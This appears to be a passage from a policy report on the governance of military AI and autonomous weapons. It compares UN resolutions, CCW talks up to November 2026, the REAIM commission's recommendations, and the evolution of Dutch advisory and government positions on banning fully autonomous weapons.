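*Pathways to Action* also calls for closer links with industry to turn principles into practical guidance. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that such links may give companies undue influence over norms and standards. Governments can reduce this risk if they know enough to judge the advice they receive, which is a good reason to take the fifth insight seriously. SIPRI has also done practical work, publishing Boulanin (2026), *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, in February and holding a closed meeting of states and companies on the lawful development and use of military AI in September.

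### From the summits to the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they have won much wider support. In 2024 the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed their first resolution by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a second one by 167 to 5, the United Nations reported. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against the second, objecting that it could lead to global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

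In 2020, Chavannes and colleagues expected states to resist binding agreements because such agreements might inhibit innovation, and hoped softer measures would avoid this resistance. The American vote against the 2025 resolution is a problem for this argument, because the resolution mainly arranged a three-day exchange of views.

The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges. They did not reach consensus, and Russia rejected any binding measure, but most agreed that further talks would be useful.

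*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution, with 171 votes in favour, which provides for a "structured dialogue". The meetings are due in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. SIPRI notes that neither the UN process nor REAIM has yet produced agreement on what the policy outcome should be. A lack of agreement also held up the CCW, although the softer approach has kept far more governments talking than a small coalition could.

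### The Global Commission and its expert note

At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), and the foreign ministry asked HCSS to act as the commission's secretariat. The commissioners include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell. In September 2025, the commission published its guidance report, *Responsible by Design*, after what HCSS describes as 18 months of work. Its main idea is that developers and institutions should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start and maintain it throughout the system's life cycle.

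RSIS finds only two of the Commission's five core recommendations in *Pathways to Action*: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. RSIS thinks cost is probably why states left out a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The network resembles the community of experts that the 2020 report recommended that governments support. States also left out a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Commission thought this risk required a treaty, even though it worked mainly on guidance and standards.

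The Commission's experts also published policy notes under their own names. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapons the way landmines are, because engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. Some of these functions, such as route planning, are harmless, but other software may contribute to civilian deaths even when a human formally makes the decision. Conn and colleagues therefore want regulators to assess each capability separately. This is a better reason to do without a definition of AWS than Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs offered.

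Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs propose a public international database that would describe each capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Developers would keep a more detailed record for each weapon, including how its capabilities interact and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment. For a drone that targets people by their faces, for instance, testers would have to ask whether it can recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering.

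Conn and colleagues take aviation as a model, where investigators trace an accident back through the whole life of the aircraft. But civil aviation has regulators who can ground an aeroplane, and the proposal gives nobody a similar power over weapons. The detailed records would mostly remain confidential, so outsiders could not check them. The focus on capabilities also does not rule out a ban. If states can define "targeting people by facial recognition" well enough to list it in a database, they can probably define it well enough to prohibit it.

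## The case for new binding rules, and where Dutch policy went

Human Rights Watch, PAX and the ICRC doubt that existing law and better standards are enough, and want states to agree new binding rules. The Dutch government, for which Chavannes and colleagues wrote their advice, sided with these organisations on the main point in 2022, when it backed a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

### The argument for a treaty

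PAX criticises current humanitarian law as too general to offer much of a framework for new weapons. The criticism appears in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an official advisory report by the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV). For example, the law does not specify how long a drone that recognises faces may search, over how large an area, or whether somebody must be able to call it back. Governments with strict or permissive answers can both claim to obey the law, and the matter may not be settled until after people have died.

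Chavannes and colleagues would reply that guidelines can supply the missing detail. But a government can drop a guideline it finds inconvenient, and the governments most likely to do so are the ones that worry everyone else. A treaty doesn't bind states that refuse to join it either. Campaigners point to anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, where willing states wrote treaties outside the CCW and hoped that the stigma would influence the others. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the great powers expect much more from autonomous weapons than they did from mines. Compliance is also harder to check, since an inspector can recognise a mine but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for human approval.

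The moral argument is that it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, however well it chooses. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for new rules. In the passage reproduced in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, they call the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

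The moral argument answers one objection to a ban that Chavannes and colleagues raise, namely that machines may one day select targets more accurately than people. Human Rights Watch also claims that humans judge more accurately and humanely. Better software could make that claim false, but the moral argument does not depend on it. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, though, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to argue that the principle justifies them. They would also have to explain how such a weapon differs morally from a mine, which kills without anyone choosing the victim.

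Chavannes and colleagues do not weigh any of this, because they treat the moral unease only as a motive for some participants. But no contract term or testing standard could satisfy someone who objects to the act itself.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Many supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. In 2021, for example, the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any use of autonomous weapons against people. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits.

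Drawing partly on the ICRC's work, the AIV and CAVV list five things such limits could cover: the kind of target, how long the weapon operates, the size of the area it operates in, the circumstances (above all whether civilians are present), and whether people can understand, monitor and switch off the system. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles does well on all five, because it fires at objects, for a short time, close to the ship, usually far from civilians and with a crew watching. A drone that spends a day over a town looking for particular faces raises serious concerns on nearly all five.

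These criteria are easier to negotiate than "meaningful human control", because diplomats can bargain over hours and square kilometres without first agreeing what "meaningful" means. They also weaken the argument by Chavannes and colleagues that it is too early for precise rules, because a limit on duration or area applies whatever software the weapon uses.

Deciding what belongs in the prohibited tier is harder. The ICRC would include every autonomous weapon that targets people. The AIV and CAVV disagree. They believe some attacks on combatants would hardly endanger civilians, and would allow these under meaningful human control. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, a survey of national positions, finds that states define autonomous weapons differently and that this strongly influences how they approach regulation. Two governments that support "a ban on fully autonomous weapons"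 may therefore have different weapons in mind.

### What the Dutch advisers recommended

On 30 June 2020, about five months after HCSS published its report, the government asked the AIV and CAVV to update their 2015 advice before the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Parliament was also pressing for action. In 2019 it had passed a motion by Sven Koopmans, of the governing VVD, that condemned autonomous weapons and called for a binding international instrument on new potential weapons of mass destruction. In May 2021 Salima Belhaj, of the liberal party D66, proposed an international treaty and an end to Dutch investment in technology that makes fully autonomous weapons possible. The AIV and CAVV thought both had identified a real problem, the lack of explicit rules, but had not distinguished clearly between fully and semi-autonomous systems.

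The advice appeared in December 2021, with an English edition the following April. The advisers now urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons, and they called this the most important change since 2015. They also wanted the Netherlands to invest more in semi-autonomous weapons, because potential enemies were doing so and people react too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile. They rejected a moratorium because it had too little international support and would be hard to apply to largely civilian technology.

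"Governing Autonomous Weapon Systems" argues that using a fully autonomous weapon is already unlawful, because the weapon cannot apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and no human applies them on its behalf. It presents a ban, set out in a new protocol to the CCW, mainly as a clearer statement of existing law.

The argument depends on the second premise. A naval mine cannot assess proportionality either, but the officer who lays it can consider beforehand which ships are likely to pass. Someone who sends an autonomous weapon into an empty stretch of sea for an hour may be able to do the same. The machine's inability to judge proportionality makes an attack unlawful only if the people who launched it could not judge it themselves, which is why predictability matters so much to the ICRC.

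The advisers' classification has a similar problem. They use a five-level scale of autonomy from the work of Noel Sharkey, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. At the first level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the fourth, the weapon does both while a human supervises and can abort. At the fifth, the weapon attacks based on goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement. The advisers would ban weapons at this level. But they list the Israeli Harpy as semi-autonomous, even though their own glossary describes it as a munition that autonomously detects and engages targets, which sounds like the fifth level. If experts who support the ban have trouble classifying an existing weapon, diplomats from countries that own it will have more trouble doing so.

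The advice is more useful on human control throughout a weapon's life. The AIV and CAVV argue that responsibility should never fall on one person alone, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process human control has to come. Developers should design against excessive trust in the machine, buyers should test for it, and commanders should know the system's limits. The cabinet could also set limits when it informs parliament of a military mission, for example by specifying that a certain weapon may be used only at sea or only in defence.

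### The government's answer

The ministers of foreign affairs and defence replied in a letter to parliament on 17 June 2022. In it, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) divide the countries in the debate into four groups:

1. countries that consider existing law adequate and want nothing more;
2. countries that want to clarify existing law but are not ready to support a ban or new obligations;
3. countries that would ban some systems, such as fully autonomous ones, and attach obligations to the rest;
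4. countries that would ban a large number of systems and impose far-reaching obligations on the rest.

They write that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group, where the advice from Chavannes and colleagues also roughly fits. With the letter, the Netherlands moved to the third.

Hoekstra and Ollongren adopted the recommendation of a ban "in full", but attached conditions that narrow it. The definition must not cover the Goalkeeper gun on Dutch frigates or the Patriot air defence system, and must not be so narrow that the ban has no practical effect. All states actively developing such weapons should join. The armed forces must also remain free to research fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. The advisers had wanted to prohibit development as well as use, and this kind of research may be hard to distinguish from development.

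The condition about membership is the most demanding. The ministers doubted that a treaty could be effective without the major military powers, so they preferred to stay in the CCW, where all of them are represented. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of the countries the Dutch government most wanted to bind could block the ban it sought there.

### How far the new policy departs from the 2020 report

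| Subject | Chavannes and colleagues (2020) | AIV and CAVV (2021) | Government (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Across the life cycle, as one option among several | Across the life cycle, as the basis for regulation | Across the life cycle, without a fixed definition |
| Article 36 reviews | Persuade more states to do them | Put the duty in national law and possibly require publication | Promote them, but no full disclosure or compulsory legislation |
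| Explainable AI | Standardise it and train personnel | Make it the basis of policy | Agrees |
| Industry | Codes of conduct and contract terms | Agreements and contract terms on design | Agrees |
| Strict liability for states | An option for fully autonomous lethal weapons | Worth considering, but needs a treaty | Will explore it |
| Export control | A problem, but no specific recommendation | Work with allies on it | Relies on EU rules and international control lists |
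| Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Not recommended | Recommended | Adopted |
| New CCW protocol | Mentioned as an option, but new law is not the main way forward | Recommended for the ban, to be explored for other systems | Supported as one possible form |

The three largely agree on practical measures. The government went further than HCSS in one respect, by promising to explore a statutory basis for the Dutch committee that carries out Article 36 reviews. It refused to also make the committee responsible for consulting industry, because this would distract the committee from legal review.

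The advisers and ministers also give proliferation more attention. Hoekstra and Ollongren say that EU rules already require an export licence for technology on the control lists, whatever its degree of autonomy, and that a bill then before parliament would let the government screen investments in sensitive technology. These measures help when a foreign buyer wants a listed component or the company that makes it, but they probably do little about unlisted products such as a camera drone and office software.

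The disagreement over a treaty is real, but smaller than the table suggests. All three want to specify how existing law applies. Chavannes and colleagues would do this mostly through guidelines and standards, whereas the AIV and CAVV want states to put at least the central prohibition in a binding text. In the 2020 report, Chavannes and colleagues favor postponing precise law because the technology is moving fast, and they want governments to help set standards because private firms have influence. The advisers see both facts as reasons to legislate, because they expect companies to write the norms if states do not. The advisers have the stronger argument, at least on what is desirable. Whether Russia or the United States would agree is a separate question, and it was the main concern of Chavannes and colleagues.

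### Traces of the report in Dutch policy

The advisers knew the HCSS report, since they cite it once, in endnote 114 of 139. The citation supports a sentence about making agreements with manufacturers so that buyers can verify key criteria, which is one of the report's practical points but hardly unique to it. They do not cite the report when they argue for a ban or discuss Article 36. The experts they consulted include Patrick Bolder of HCSS, but not Chavannes, Klonowska or Sweijs.

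Klonowska had a small, indirect part in the advisers' legal chapter. The advisers based it on *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021), a paper they had commissioned from Berenice Boutin of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. Klonowska, by then a junior researcher there, helped draft the paper's section on individual criminal responsibility, which is more careful on the subject than the 2020 report. According to the section, an operator with little control may lack the necessary intent, but a programmer who deliberately makes a weapon violate the law could certainly be liable, and a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon might be reckless.

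Boutin does not cite the HCSS report but reaches much the same conclusion, that states should first implement and enforce existing law, with interpretative guidance and technical standards, rather than seek a new treaty. The advisory bodies therefore went further than their own legal paper, which Boutin wrote.

The ministers' letter does not mention the HCSS report. A footnote on government-funded studies lists work by SIPRI, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The same two ministries had funded the HCSS research, so the footnote could have included it, but the list may be incomplete. A web search for the report's title found no reviews or scholarly citations, though one search can easily miss some. On this evidence, the report was a minor source for the advice and had no demonstrable effect on the change of policy, which went against the report's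 main legal recommendation.

### The talks up to November 2026

Governments have shown most support for new rules in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023, after Guterres and Spoljaric had called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour. A second resolution a year later received 166 votes, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The resolutions are not binding, and neither opened treaty negotiations.

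Meanwhile, dissatisfaction with the CCW grew. SIPRI reports pressure from various sides to move the debate to other forums, where many people expect faster progress. But the GGE did produce a draft under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, who became its chair in 2024. Versions from 2025 refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which avoids the disputed word "meaningful" and is close to the Dutch view that the necessary degree of control depends on the situation. When states met for the review conference on 16 November 2026, they had a text that, according to Travers (2026) in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, could form the basis of a future instrument.

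According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a commentary from earlier in the year, states at the UN talks could continue the existing work, start negotiating a treaty, or give up the effort and look for another approach. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. Russia blocked this by objecting to the word "negotiate", and the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

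The choice of verb matters, though perhaps less than the reactions suggest. States can improve a draft without formally negotiating it, and in 2028 they might have something close to a treaty text. But nobody has promised to make it binding, and a single state can still block it. Activists say that armed forces have already used drones capable of attacking independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Two more years may be enough for large-scale use to begin.

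The Netherlands was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. That is weak evidence of its view of a treaty, because a government whose ambassador has chaired the talks has reason not to take sides in public. Hoekstra and Ollongren described their 2022 letter as the new basis for Dutch policy. Its central commitments are a ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully and human judgement over the rest. If Russia keeps refusing, the Dutch government will have to decide whether to accept a ban without the major powers, which the ministers thought in 2022 was unlikely to work.
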